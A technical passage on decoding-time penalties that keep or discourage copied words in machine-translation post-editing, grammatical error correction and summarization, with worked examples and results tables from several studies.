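The penalty enters the sum as a ninth part. Its value is 0 for every token that occurs in the draft and −1 for every other token in the vocabulary:

total score(w) = weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities + λₚ × penalty(w)

The 2016 paper refers only to words missing from the system's "input", which could include the English source, but the 2017 paper specifies that words are checked only against the draft.

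In the decoder, the penalty is a matrix with one row for each sentence in the batch and one column for each token in the vocabulary. If every word of the menu draft were a single token and the vocabulary had 40,000 tokens, the draft's row would have eight 0s and 39,992 entries of −1. The draft stays the same throughout decoding, so the decoder can fill in the row once and reuse it at every step. This takes almost no time compared with running eight networks.

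The penalty can change which word is chosen. Suppose word A is in the draft and word B is not. The draft model scores B higher, and the source model scores A slightly higher.

| | A (in the draft) | B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model, weight 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Source model, weight 0.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Weighted sum | −1.14 | −0.76 |
| With a penalty weight of 0.3 | −1.14 | −1.06 |
| With a penalty weight of 0.5 | −1.14 | −1.26 |

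Without a penalty, B scores 0.38 higher than the draft's word, so the decoder chooses B. If the penalty's weight exceeds 0.38, the decoder keeps the draft's word. The penalty therefore blocks only changes whose score advantage is smaller than its weight.

A tuned weight determines how much the 2016 penalty counts. Lopes and colleagues, who later developed their own version, describe the penalty as having a fixed value of −1, but that is true only of the entries in its matrix. The weights are in *Winning system of the WMT 2016 APE shared task* (2017), a release of the models and settings from Marian, the translation toolkit that Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz used. The four draft models have a combined weight of 0.30, the four source models 0.19, and the penalty 0.39.

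Only the ratios between these numbers matter, because multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The weights of the eight models add up to 0.49. If we scale all the weights so that these eight add up to 1, as in the invented step, the penalty's weight becomes 0.79, and A wins easily. A new word has to be about 2.2 times as probable as the best word from the draft to outrank it, averaged over the models according to their weights.

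The new word needs a larger probability advantage when only one kind of model favors it. If the source models give the two words equal probability, the draft models have to make the new word about 3.6 times as probable as the old one. If the draft models give them equal probability, the source models have to make the new word about eight times as probable. Both figures assume that the four models of each kind agree. In the menu example, only the source models could supply "Satz", so the correction would need the eightfold advantage.

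Two of the four source models have small negative weights, both −0.03, so a word's score falls as either model's probability for it rises. This seems odd for a translation model, but the four are successive snapshots of one training run, and their probabilities are probably very similar. A tuner can then raise one model's weight and lower another's with little effect on the total score, so the combined weight of the four is more informative than any single weight.

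The source models also account for 38 per cent of the total model weight, compared with about 20 per cent in the tuning with one model of each kind and no penalty. Perhaps the source models could be given more weight because the penalty already helped preserve the draft. This is only a guess, since the two set-ups differ in other ways.

The decoder divides each completed sentence's total score by the sentence's length, so the penalty contributes its weight multiplied by the proportion of output tokens that do not occur in the draft. This proportion is 1 minus the overlap precision, except that a word from the draft counts as a match every time the output repeats it. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz therefore describe the penalty as a bias towards precision.

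### Results on the development and test sets

The team reported results on the development set as they added each part:

| System | TER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected drafts | 25.14 | 62.92 |
| One draft model | 23.37 | 66.71 |
| Four draft models | 23.23 | 66.88 |
| One source model | 32.31 | 53.89 |
| Four source models | 31.42 | 55.41 |
| Four draft and four source models | 22.38 | 68.07 |
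| The same with the penalty | 21.46 | 68.94 |

A single draft model brought almost half of the total improvement of 3.68 TER points. Using four snapshots instead of one added only 0.14.

Used alone, the source models did much worse than the unedited drafts, but adding them to the draft models lowered TER by 0.85 points. They supply information that the draft has lost, and the weights limit how much they can worsen the rest of the output. TER also understates their quality, because the references are corrected drafts.

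The penalty lowered TER by a further 0.92 points, slightly more than the source models had. But the team measured this gain on the same 1,000 sentences they had used to tune the weights and choose the snapshots. Adding a component with its own weight should rarely raise TER on tuning data, since the tuner can set that weight close to zero. Some of the gain could therefore come from overfitting to these sentences, but probably not all of it, because the gain amounts to about 180 edits and one extra weight gives the tuner little room to overfit 1,000 sentences.

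On the test set, the organisers scored the full system and a second entry that used only the four draft models. Bojar and colleagues also counted how many of the 2,000 sentences each system changed, and whether TER improved or worsened. The table includes the main entry from the next-best team, at the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), and a basic phrase-based post-editor that the organisers ran for comparison.

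| System | TER | BLEU | Changed | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected drafts | 24.76 | 62.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic phrase-based post-editor | 24.64 | 63.47 | 700 | 320 | 253 |
| FBK | 23.94 | 64.75 | 654 | 384 | 153 |
| Four draft models | 23.06 | 66.09 | 1,475 | 776 | 386 |
| Full system with the penalty | 21.52 | 67.65 | 1,613 | 935 | 374 |

On the test set, the full system beat the four draft models by 1.54 points. It had beaten them by 1.77 on the development set, so most of the advantage carried over to new sentences. The second entry lacks both the source models and the penalty, so we can't tell from the test results how much each contributed. If the source models gained as much on the test set as on the development set, the penalty added about 0.7 points. That estimate would be lower if the source models gained more on the test set, and higher if they gained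 less.

To settle this, someone would have to remove the penalty, retune the eight remaining weights on the development set, and score the result on the test set. Marian's release contains the models and settings for this experiment. A second useful experiment would run the draft models with the penalty but without the source models. The penalty might be most useful when source models are present, since they translate from scratch and so are more likely to propose words that the draft lacks.

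It is also unclear whether the penalty made the system edit less. The full system changed 138 more sentences than the four draft models, improving 159 more and worsening 12 fewer. A penalty on new words should, if anything, reduce the number of changes, so the increase probably comes from the source models. Comparing the TER between outputs and drafts with and without the penalty would have measured its effect directly, but the 2016 paper reports neither figure.

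According to edit counts published by Bojar and colleagues, the full system made roughly 4,850 edits to the test drafts, or about 14 per 100 words. The human editors' versions differ from the same drafts by about 8,700 edits. The system changed four sentences in five but made only a little over half as many edits as the people did. Every 100 of its edits brought the text about 24 edits closer to the human post-edits. FBK's system did slightly better on this measure, at about 29, but it made only about 1,000 edits and so left far more errors in place.

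The win cannot be credited to the penalty alone, or even to neural models alone. Software documentation is more repetitive than the news text of the 2015 task, and repeated errors are easier to learn. No system in the 2015 task had beaten the uncorrected drafts. Repetition cannot explain the whole result, because the basic phrase-based post-editor gained only 0.12 points on the same software documentation. The winning system also trained on millions of artificial triplets, and Bojar and colleagues could not tell whether its lead came from the neural models or the extra data.

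Human judges agreed with the automatic ranking. In one round, they compared versions of 200 sentences, using the human post-edit as a guide, and clearly ranked the system first. In another, they compared versions of 100 sentences without a guide, and the human post-edits were included in the ranking. The judges ranked the human post-edits first and the system second, and it was the only system they rated significantly better than the uncorrected drafts. They saw only each team's main entry, so they did not evaluate the version without the source models and penalty.

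The single dual-attention model that Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz built a year later had no penalty and scored 20.69 TER on the same test set. Some of that progress came from better training, since even their new draft-only model beat the four draft models of 2016. Still, one network that reads both texts together did better than eight separate models combined with a penalty for departing from the draft. The 2017 comparison doesn't include a dual-attention model with the penalty, so it doesn't show whether combining the two would have worked better.

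### Word order, omissions and subwords

The penalty treats the draft as an unordered collection of tokens. A sentence with all the draft's words in a scrambled order incurs no penalty, and neither does one that repeats a draft word five times. The neural models have to rule out such sentences by giving them low probabilities.

Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz chose this design to leave the models free to reorder words. They considered neural models naturally good at word order and fluency, and corrections to German often involve moving a verb. Bojar and colleagues counted more than 450 shifts among their system's edits, about 9 per cent of the total, and only 26 among FBK's. The penalty therefore left plenty of room for reordering, but the difference can't be credited to it, because FBK used phrase-based models and there are no separate counts for the winning team's draft models. Wijesiri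 and colleagues later made the penalty sensitive to position by comparing each token only with a small window of the draft.

Omissions are a more serious weakness. A penalty cannot apply to a missing draft word during decoding, because the word may still appear later. Only a finished sentence can be checked for missing words. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz point out that a system could use such a check to re-rank its finished candidates, but they did not try it. Re-ranking would still fail whenever every candidate in the beam had dropped the same word.

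Because new words carry a cost and deletions do not, the penalty can even favour an omission over a correction. Take three ways of dealing with "festlegen" in the menu draft, treating each word as one token and using the released weight of 0.386:

| Output | New tokens | Penalty in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Human post-edit, with "Satz" in quotation marks | 3 of 10 | −0.116 |
| "festlegen" replaced with "aus" | 1 of 8 | −0.048 |
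| "festlegen" deleted | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The penalty alone ranks the correct version last and the version that merely deletes the word first. It adds nothing for a deleted word, as with the dropped "not" in the valve instruction. The models' scores have to correct this ranking, and a source model can help by giving a high probability to the word that would otherwise be missing.

Using subwords creates another weakness, which the 2016 paper does not discuss. The penalty checks vocabulary tokens, many of which are pieces of words, so the decoder can assemble a new word from permitted pieces. For example, the vocabulary might split "Drucker" ("printer") into "Druck" and "er", and "Bildschirm" ("screen") into "Bild" and "schirm". If both words are in the draft, the decoder can write "Bilder" ("pictures") without penalty.

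The models limit this risk too, because they give little probability to a word that makes no sense in its context. The opposite problem may matter more in practice. A new word that the vocabulary splits into three pieces incurs the penalty three times if none of them is in the draft. With the released weights, the models would have to favour it by a factor of about 11, compared with 2.2 for a new word that is a single token. A correction that introduces a technical term or a name therefore needs much stronger support from the models than one that introduces a common word.

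Subwords also have advantages. If the draft contains an unfamiliar name, the decoder can reproduce it without penalty because all of its pieces are exempt. If the vocabulary splits a word before its ending, correcting the ending incurs at most one penalty because the stem is already in the draft.

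## Choosing what the penalty applies to and how it enters the score

The 2016 post-editing penalty exempts every word of the draft, penalizes all other tokens equally, and checks one token at a time. Later systems changed each of these choices, and some reversed the penalty so that it applies to words that appear in the input.

### Which words are exempt

If the first translation system has garbled a name, a penalty that checks only the draft counts the correct spelling as a new word, even though it is in the source. For their 2019 post-editor, Lopes and colleagues therefore exempted the tokens of both texts. Their conservativeness penalty subtracts a number c from the score of every token that occurs in neither the source nor the draft:

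new score(w) = score(w) − c, if w is in neither text

new score(w) = score(w), if w is in at least one of them

The model behind it has a single vocabulary for both languages, so the software can look for an English token in a German output. It comes from Correia and Martins (2019), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Automatic Post-Editing with Transfer Learning*, who built a post-editor from BERT, a network pre-trained to fill in missing words in 104 languages. On drafts from a phrase-based system, their post-editor lowered TER from 24.24 to 19.34 after training on only 23,000 triplets. Lopes and colleagues used the same design on drafts from a neural system, which contained far fewer errors, and without a penalty it made them worse:

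| System | TER on the development set |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected drafts | 15.08 |
| Post-editor without a penalty | 15.65 |
| Post-editor with c = 1.7, subtracted from logits | 15.03 |
| Post-editor with c = 1.5, subtracted from log-probabilities | 14.84 |

With c at 1.5, a new word must be about 4.5 times as probable as the best exempt word to outrank it at the same step. In the 2016 system, the factor was about 2.2. A stricter penalty makes sense when the drafts are better, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

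On the test set, the full system lowered TER from 16.84 to 16.08 (16.06 in the official table) and statistically tied for first place with three other teams. The penalty was one of several changes. The team also made 3.3 million artificial triplets from text close to the task's subject, and weighted each training example by 1 minus its TER so that drafts needing few edits counted most. They had no time for an ablation, which removes one component at a time. The development results do isolate the penalty, because the last three rows use the same post-editor, but the team chose c on those same sentences.

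They also did not compare exempting both texts with exempting only the draft, so a benefit for names is reasonable to expect, but they did not measure it. Exempting the source can also do harm. In the menu example, the English word "Set" becomes exempt while the correct German word "Satz" is still penalized. The penalty then favours leaving the menu's name in English, which is wrong if the German software has translated menus.

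Wijesiri and colleagues instead exempted only the draft tokens near the current position. Language-model software often has a built-in repetition penalty that covers far more than the draft. It rescales the score of every token that occurs in the prompt or in the output so far, and the prompt may include instructions as well as the text to correct. Staruch and Graliński (2026) used this penalty in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* to correct texts in English, German and Ukrainian, a task that resembles post-editing without a source.

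The instruction words seem to matter little, since models fine-tuned with a detailed prompt and models fine-tuned with no instructions responded to the setting in much the same way. Including the output so far means that a new word is treated like the input's words once the model has written it. This helps when a corrected term comes up again, but it also makes needless repetition easier.

### Logits or log-probabilities

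A developer can subtract the penalty c from the logits before the softmax or from the log-probabilities after it. If c is subtracted from the logits, the softmax's rescaling can cancel most of the penalty.

Suppose the model gives a new word a probability of 0.99 and a word from the draft 0.01, and c is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from the new word's logit multiplies its share by e^−1.5, or 0.223, and the softmax then divides by the new total:

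0.99 × 0.223 = 0.221

0.221 / (0.221 + 0.01) = 0.957

The new word's log-probability falls from −0.01 to −0.04, a cost of about 0.03. Subtracting 1.5 from the log-probability costs the full 1.5, because nothing rescales the result. The gap between the two versions shrinks as the new word becomes less probable. In this table, exempt words hold all the remaining probability:

| Probability of the new word | After the logit penalty | Cost on logits | Cost on log-probabilities |
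|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.957 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.182 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 1.46 | 1.5 |

Greedy decoding picks the same token with or without rescaling, because rescaling adds the same amount to the log-probability of every token at that step. In the worked example, that amount is 1.47, and the new word leads the draft's word by 3.1 either way.

Beam search may choose differently, because it compares partial outputs whose earlier steps received different adjustments. For example, one of two equally long partial outputs might have a total log-probability of −2 and contain a single new word, which had a probability of 0.99. The other might have a total of −3 and contain only draft words, chosen at steps where new words had almost no probability. Penalizing logits gives totals of −2.03 and −3, so the output with the new word still ranks higher. Penalizing log-probabilities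 gives −3.5 and −3, so the output with only draft words ranks higher.

When the penalty is applied to log-probabilities, the total penalty therefore depends only on how many new tokens an output contains. The 2016 penalty works the same way, with its tuned weight in place of c. When the penalty is applied to logits, it barely lowers the score of a new token that the model gives nearly all the probability. This is an advantage only if such tokens are usually right. Like the logit version, Wijesiri and colleagues' penalty rescales the probabilities.

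Lopes and colleagues had expected logits to work better, but log-probabilities gave the lower TER with a beam of four (14.84 against 15.03) and with a beam of six (14.87 against 15.05). They suggest that penalizing after the softmax makes the output more conservative. The arithmetic supports this, since only the log-probability version lowers the score of a strongly preferred correction by the full penalty. Still, a difference of 0.19 points on the sentences used for tuning is weak evidence. Running both versions with the same c and a beam of one would test the explanation, because their outputs should then be identical.

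Software can switch between penalizing logits and penalizing log-probabilities without the developer noticing. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, the functions that adjust token scores receive logits in ordinary decoding but log-probabilities in beam search, according to the documentation page *Utilities for Generation*. A separate setting, off by default, rescales the scores after all adjustments. Hugging Face's *Generation* page "highly" recommends turning it on, but with beam search this is equivalent to penalizing logits, which did worse for Lopes and colleagues.

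The difference matters more when a penalty multiplies scores instead of subtracting from them. The repetition penalty divides a positive logit by r and multiplies a negative one by r, so an r below 1 favours tokens from the prompt. With r at 0.95, a prompt token with a logit of 20 gains 1.05, while one with a logit of 5 gains 0.26.

The effect therefore depends on the size of the logits, even though only the differences between them determine the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. If the first token is in the prompt and r is 1.1, its logit drops from 2 to 1.8 in the first case, and it remains the most probable token. In the second case, its logit drops from 12 to 10.9, which is below the second token's 11. This may be why a value that suits one model doesn't suit another. Staruch and Graliński found that fine-tuned models reacted more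 abruptly to the setting than the others, and suggest that fine-tuning changes the size or spread of the logits.

The paper mentions an older alternative, Align-and-Predict Decoding, which multiplies log-probabilities and adjusts only the source token that comes next in the text. This method is more precise but needs custom decoding software, and the paper does not compare the two methods experimentally.

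### When copying is the error

In translation, the model can copy too much. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, studied an English–German model that started from mBART, a network pre-trained to restore damaged sentences. Restoring a sentence means copying about 65 per cent of its tokens, whereas translation requires copying fewer than 10 per cent. After 100 steps of translation training, the model copied 89 per cent of its words. Most of this copying had disappeared by the end of training, but the model still copied more than one trained from scratch.

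Liu and colleagues define two measures, both of which count whole words and ignore punctuation:

Copying ratio = output words that also occur in the source / all output words

Copying error rate = copied words that do not occur in the reference / all copied words

One test sentence contains "Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi", which the human translation renders as "Feldmarschall Hussein Tantawi". The pre-trained model produced "Militärischer Feldherr Marshal Hussein Tantawi war anwesend." Three of its seven words are copied from the source, so the copying ratio is 43 per cent. One of those three, "Marshal", is not in the human translation, so the copying error rate is 33 per cent.

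Both measures rely on string matching, so they can misclassify words. A German "in" counts as a copy if the English sentence contains "in", and a correctly copied word counts as an error if the human translator chose a different one.

To reduce copying, Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of every source token, except punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, by a factor α. They call this the copying penalty, although a factor above 1 rewards copying. An α of 0.7 gave the best BLEU score on development data. This subtracts 0.36 from the log-probability of each copied token, so the model still copies a word when no translation comes close to it in probability.

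| English–German news | BLEU | Copying ratio (%) | Copying error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | – | 8.5 | – |
| Trained from scratch | 28.3 | 9.3 | 17.4 |
| Pre-trained | 29.4 | 10.8 | 27.6 |
| Pre-trained, with α = 0.7 | 29.6 | 9.2 | 16.8 |

Multiplying the two rates shows that, out of every 1,000 output words, wrong copies fell from about 30 to 15, while right ones fell only from about 78 to 77. The penalty was therefore much more selective than its simple rule suggests, probably because the model gives high probabilities to names it should copy. BLEU rose by only 0.2 overall because wrong copies are rare, but it rose by 0.5, from 26.2 to 26.7, on the 1,229 sentences whose reference contains no copied words.

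Proper nouns benefited most, with the error rate among copied ones falling from 27.3 to 15.1 per cent. The output also became more fluent, as measured by a separate German language model. The output's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, fell from 95.1 to 62.3.

Whether it was better to encourage or discourage copying depended on the subject of the text. Liu and colleagues also trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on other fields. For software and other information technology (IT) text, a factor of 1.2, which encourages copying, raised BLEU from 29.8 to 31.5. They suggest that IT text contains more words that should stay as they are.

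Copying a word is thus an error when a good output would have changed it, which usually happens with a foreign-language source but rarely with a decent draft. A developer can decide whether to penalize copied words or new ones by comparing the copying ratio of the system's outputs with that of human versions of similar text. The penalty should apply to copied words if the system copies more than people do, and to new words if it copies less.

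A post-editor has inputs of both kinds, and exempting the whole source treats them alike. The conservativeness penalty would have exempted "Marshal" just as it exempts "Tantawi". Exempting only the source's names, numbers and codes would avoid this, but the software would have to recognise them.

Staruch and Graliński tested three language models on grammatical error correction in three languages, using each model with a prompt alone and in two fine-tuned versions. They scored the models' edits against human ones with F0.5, a version of the F1 score that gives precision more weight than recall. In all 27 combinations, the best score came with a penalty factor below 1, which favours words from the prompt. But on another English benchmark, two fine-tuned models did best with no penalty.

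The gains were largest for models without fine-tuning, which tend to over-edit. One of them gained 7.2 points of F0.5 on Ukrainian and 11.75 points of precision, while no fine-tuned model gained more than 1.07 points of F0.5. These are best cases, because Staruch and Graliński picked the factor on the same texts they scored. Factors above 1 led to more rewriting. At the highest value, one model replaced the correct phrase "in spite of" with "despite".

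Sometimes the aim is to make the model edit more. Kepler, Trénous and colleagues (2019), in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT19 Translation Quality Estimation Shared Task*, used a post-editor to find wrong words in a translation. They let it correct the translation, then marked the words it had changed as bad. A cautious post-editor would leave many errors unmarked, so they gave the conservativeness penalty a negative value, which rewards new words.

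On English–German development data, this component labelled words better than any other single model, with an F1 score of 0.424 against 0.414 for the next best. On English–Russian it scored 0.252, below a simple linear model at 0.284. These scores measure the whole component, so they don't show how much the negative penalty contributed.

A reward on log-probabilities also needs more care than a penalty. With c at −1.5, a new word with a log-probability of −0.5 gets a score of +1. Adding the word then raises the sentence's total score, so beam search may favour outputs that keep adding new words. Lopes and colleagues tried only positive values of c, but warn that with negative values the score may need to be capped at zero.

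### Rewarding phrases and limiting long copies

All the penalties so far check single tokens and so ignore the order of the words. Zhang, Utiyama and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Neural Machine Translation with Retrieved Translation Pieces*, rewarded phrases of up to four tokens. Their phrases come from human translations of similar sentences, which avoids the problem of comparing strings across languages. The method has four steps:

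1. Search the training data for up to 100 source sentences that resemble the input.
2. Give each one a similarity score, which is 1 minus its edit distance from the input divided by the length of the longer sentence.
3. Collect phrases from its translation, leaving out any that contain a word aligned with a source word the input does not share.
4. While translating, add a reward to the log-probability of every token that completes one of these phrases.

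The reward is a tuned weight multiplied by the sum of the similarity scores of all the phrases that the token completes. If two ten-word sentences differ in two words, the similarity is 0.8. With the weight of 1.5 used for German, a token that matches only as a single word gains 1.2, which multiplies its probability by about 3. A token that also completes matching phrases of two, three and four words gains 4.8, a factor of about 120. The reward therefore strongly favors finishing a phrase that the decoder has begun.

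On European Union law, which is highly repetitive, BLEU rose from 43.76 to 50.15 for English–German and by 5 to 6 points for French and Spanish. Output length barely changed, so the reward did not simply encourage longer sentences. When Zhang and colleagues gave every phrase the same reward, regardless of how similar its sentence was to the input, the English–German score was only 47.13.

Nearly all the benefit depends on finding a close match. BLEU rose from 60.93 to 73.26 on the half of the German test sentences most similar to the training data, but only from 32.25 to 34.28 on the other half. There was no significant improvement on news, where only about 5 per cent of sentences had a match with a similarity of at least 0.5, compared with 56 per cent of the legal sentences.

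A post-editor could take its phrases from the draft instead. A scrambled sentence would then lose most of the reward, whereas the 2016 penalty does not affect it. But corrections would also lose more of it. Changing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks ten matches (one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four), and moving a German verb would break even more. The weight would therefore have to be much smaller than for single tokens.

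Summarization researchers have mostly tried to reduce copying, since their models tend to copy whole sentences. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) used the pointer-generator of See and colleagues, which computes a generation share at every step, the weight it gives to generating a word rather than copying one. They penalized any partial summary whose average share fell below a target of 0.4. This penalty needs no string matching, but it works only for models that compute a generation share.

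The proportion of 25-word runs copied from the article fell from 28.72 to 3.93 per cent. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, fell from 38.82 to 36.22. Weber and colleagues give one of the new summaries as an example of better condensing. It says photos of detainees "may have been made public right away", while the article says they won't be.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often such errors occur. Their decoder multiplies a summary's probability by a discount for every run of words copied from the article:

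discount = 2^(−length² / h²)

The setting h is the length of copied run at which the discount halves the probability. With h at 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by 16. Two separate runs of four divide it by only 4, so the discount mainly discourages long runs. During decoding, each further word in a copied run reduces the probability more sharply than the last: the first multiplies it by 0.96, the fourth by 0.74 and the eighth by 0.52. Inverting the discount rewards copying.

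For each setting, crowd workers judged whether one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries agreed with the article. The models were trained on two collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. "New wording" is Dreyer and colleagues' measure of how little of a summary's wording comes from the article. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | New wording, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual, CNN/Daily Mail | New wording, XSum | Factual, XSum |
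|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reward, h = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| None | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Copying limit, h = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Copying limit, h = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

For both models, summaries became less accurate as they copied less. But the difference between the models was much larger than the effect of the settings. An even stronger reward brought new wording in the XSum summaries down to 55.8 per cent, yet only 53.7 per cent of the summaries were factual. The CNN/Daily Mail model did far better even when the decoder forced it to reword more than 70 per cent.

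The training data probably explains much of the difference. Dreyer and colleagues also trained two models on a third collection, one on the first 800 words of each article and the other on the first 500. The 500-word model was less accurate (66.5 per cent against 73.5), and they suggest that it had learned to invent details because its reference summaries included details missing from the shortened articles. A copying reward can limit this tendency but does not remove it.

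A reward for input words can even cause a false statement. The Transformers library has one, designed to prevent hallucination in tasks such as summarization. In the documentation's own example, the prompt names Alice and Bob and then begins a sentence about the name of the third member. Without the reward, the model writes that the name "was not mentioned". With it, the model writes that the third member's name was Bob. (The scales of the library's two settings also run in opposite directions. A value above 1 encourages prompt words here, but discourages them in the ordinary repetition penalty.)

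The library can also ban every sequence of tokens of a chosen length that occurs in the input. Hugging Face describes this as a way to stop a chatbot from echoing the user. With a length of two, a post-editing model could never keep two neighbouring words of the draft.

The main forms compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | Where it acts | Usual direction | Length of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
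| Post-editing penalty, 2016 | Tokens not in the draft | Weighted sum of log-probabilities | Keeps the draft's words | One token |
| Conservativeness penalty, 2019 | Tokens in neither source nor draft | Logits or log-probabilities | Keeps input words; a negative value favours new ones | One token |
| Moving-window penalty, 2026 | Tokens not in the nearby part of the draft | Probabilities, then rescaled | Keeps the draft's words | One token, near its position |
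| Copying penalty, 2021 | Tokens in the source | Probabilities | Below 1 discourages copying; above 1 encourages it | One token |
| Repetition penalty, as used in 2026 | Tokens in the prompt or the output so far | Logits | Below 1 keeps input words; above 1 favours new ones | One token |
| Retrieved phrases, 2018 | Phrases from translations of similar sentences | Log-probabilities | Favours known phrases | One to four tokens |
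| Generation-share penalty, 2018 | Summaries with a low average generation share | Beam score | Discourages copying | No string matching |
| Copied-run discount, 2021 | Runs of words copied from the article | Probabilities | Discourages long copies; the inverse encourages them | Any length |

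## Tuning the penalty and telling when it cannot help

The teams of 2016 and 2019 tuned their penalties to get the best score from a post-editor, while Wijesiri and colleagues use a penalty to find out why a post-editor has failed. A model trained on human post-edits may still move drafts further from the human version. We can't tell from its score whether it makes some useful changes among many harmful ones, or only harmful ones. Raising a penalty can separate the two cases, because it moves the model gradually from free editing towards copying the draft. If the output at some intermediate strength is closer to the human version than the draft is, the model has learned useful corrections.

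Most of the experiments pair English with Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and 4B, two small decoder-only language models, and NLLB-600M, an encoder-decoder translation model.

### A window that moves along the draft

During decoding, a pointer marks a position in the draft. The tokens up to k positions before and after it form a window, and the penalty applies to every token outside that window. With k at 2, the usual setting, five draft tokens are exempt at each step:

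new probability(w) ∝ p(w) × exp(−λ × d(w))

Here p(w) is the model's probability for token w, and d(w) is 0 if w is in the window and 1 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the decoder rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ at 2, the penalty multiplies the probability of a token outside the window by 0.135 before rescaling, so the model must rate that token more than 7.4 times as probable as the most probable token in the window for it to rank first. With λ at 5, the token must be about 148 times as probable.

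In the menu example, when the pointer is at "Menü", the window holds "Tastaturbefehlssatz", "im", "Menü", "festlegen" and the full stop. "Satz" incurs the penalty, and so does "Wählen", which is in the draft but too far back. A scrambled sentence, which escaped the penalty in 2016, therefore now incurs it. But a German verb that has to move across half the sentence now counts as a new word. The five-token window may also cover only two or three words if the vocabulary splits words into pieces.

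The pointer advances when the decoder writes a token from the window and stays still otherwise. If a correction replaces a long stretch of the draft, the pointer falls behind. Wijesiri and colleagues write that the window then effectively widens until the two texts match again, but their pseudocode keeps it at a fixed width.

### Running the sweep

The test needs a fine-tuned model and a held-out set of triplets:

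1. Compute the TER of the unedited drafts against the human post-edits.
2. Let the model post-edit the whole set with λ at 0.
3. Repeat with larger values, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5, until TER stops changing.
4. Plot TER against λ and compare the lowest point with the TER of the drafts.

Each value costs one decoding pass, and the penalty itself adds less than 5 per cent to the running time. No retraining is necessary.

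As with the earlier penalties, a gain is slightly overstated when it is measured on the same sentences used to choose λ. Wijesiri and colleagues tuned λ on a validation set only for literary text, where the best value was 2.5. For the other data, they chose the value that scored best on the evaluation sentences themselves. On their set of poor drafts, that value was 2, which gave a TER of 55.21. The value tuned on literary text would have given 56.05, reducing the gain over the unedited drafts from 3.98 points to 3.14. Choosing λ on one part of the held-out data and measuring the gain on another gives a fairer figure.

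The paper and its appendices don't specify whether the decoder was greedy, but one result suggests that it wasn't. Dividing all the model's logits by 2 to make it less confident raised the TER of free editing on literature from 25.84 to 27.63. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which token is most probable, so greedy decoding would have produced the same text. Beam search or random sampling could explain the change. With beam search, the rescaling in the formula affects which output is chosen, as it does for penalties on logits. If the decoder used sampling, some of the small rises and dips in the curves are due to chance.

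### Four kinds of curve

Wijesiri and colleagues sort the curves into four outcomes, each with its own next step. The last three columns give TER.

| Curve | What to do | Example | Draft | Free editing | Best with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dips below the draft | Use the model with the penalty | Sinhala, poor drafts | 59.19 | 56.89 | 55.21 |
| | | Marathi | 22.93 | 22.24 | 21.73 |
| Lowest with no penalty | Use the model as it is | Sinhala news | 7.93 | 7.91 | 8.12 |
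| Falls only to the draft's level | Keep the drafts; make the post-edits more consistent | Sinhala literature | 24.98 | 25.85 | 24.98 |
| Levels off above the draft | Improve the data or the drafts before retraining | Sinhala literature, NLLB-600M | 24.98 | 30.78 | 29.59 |

(All rows except the last are for Gemma 3 1B.)

On the poor drafts, which came from NLLB-1.3B, editing without the penalty lowered TER by 2.30 points, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 1.68. With λ at 5, TER rose back to 58.55 because the model copied too many of the drafts' mistakes.

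For English–Marathi, free editing gained 0.69 points and the penalty added 0.51. The total is modest compared with the best entry for this pair in the 2022 WMT task, which lowered TER by 3.49 points (Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*). The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wijesiri and colleagues had no references for the test set and used the development set. Still, any gain on this pair is worth having, since no official entry in the following year's task improved on the drafts (Bhattacharyya, 2023).

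The sweep is most useful when free editing fails but some value of λ still lowers TER. On Sinhala texts about maths and health, free editing raised TER from 24.30 to 24.99, and a developer who looked only at this score would have discarded the model. Setting λ to 2 lowered TER to 24.09, but this may be luck, since the test used only 720 sentences and the neighbouring values of 1 and 2.5 gave 24.57 and 24.58, both worse than the drafts. The result for Wikipedia articles is more convincing. Free editing left TER almost unchanged at 14.88, and three successive values of λ lowered it to between 14.45 and 14.52. The conservativeness penalty of 2019 had also rescued a post-editor that made its drafts worse without it.

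**Curves that are lowest with no penalty.** The news example only weakly supports using the model without a penalty. The model changed 37.7 per cent of the sentences but improved TER by only 0.02 points, so a user who has to check the changes might prefer the drafts. NLLB-600M on the poor drafts is a clearer case. It lowered TER from 59.19 to 57.14 without a penalty, and every positive value of λ made the result worse.

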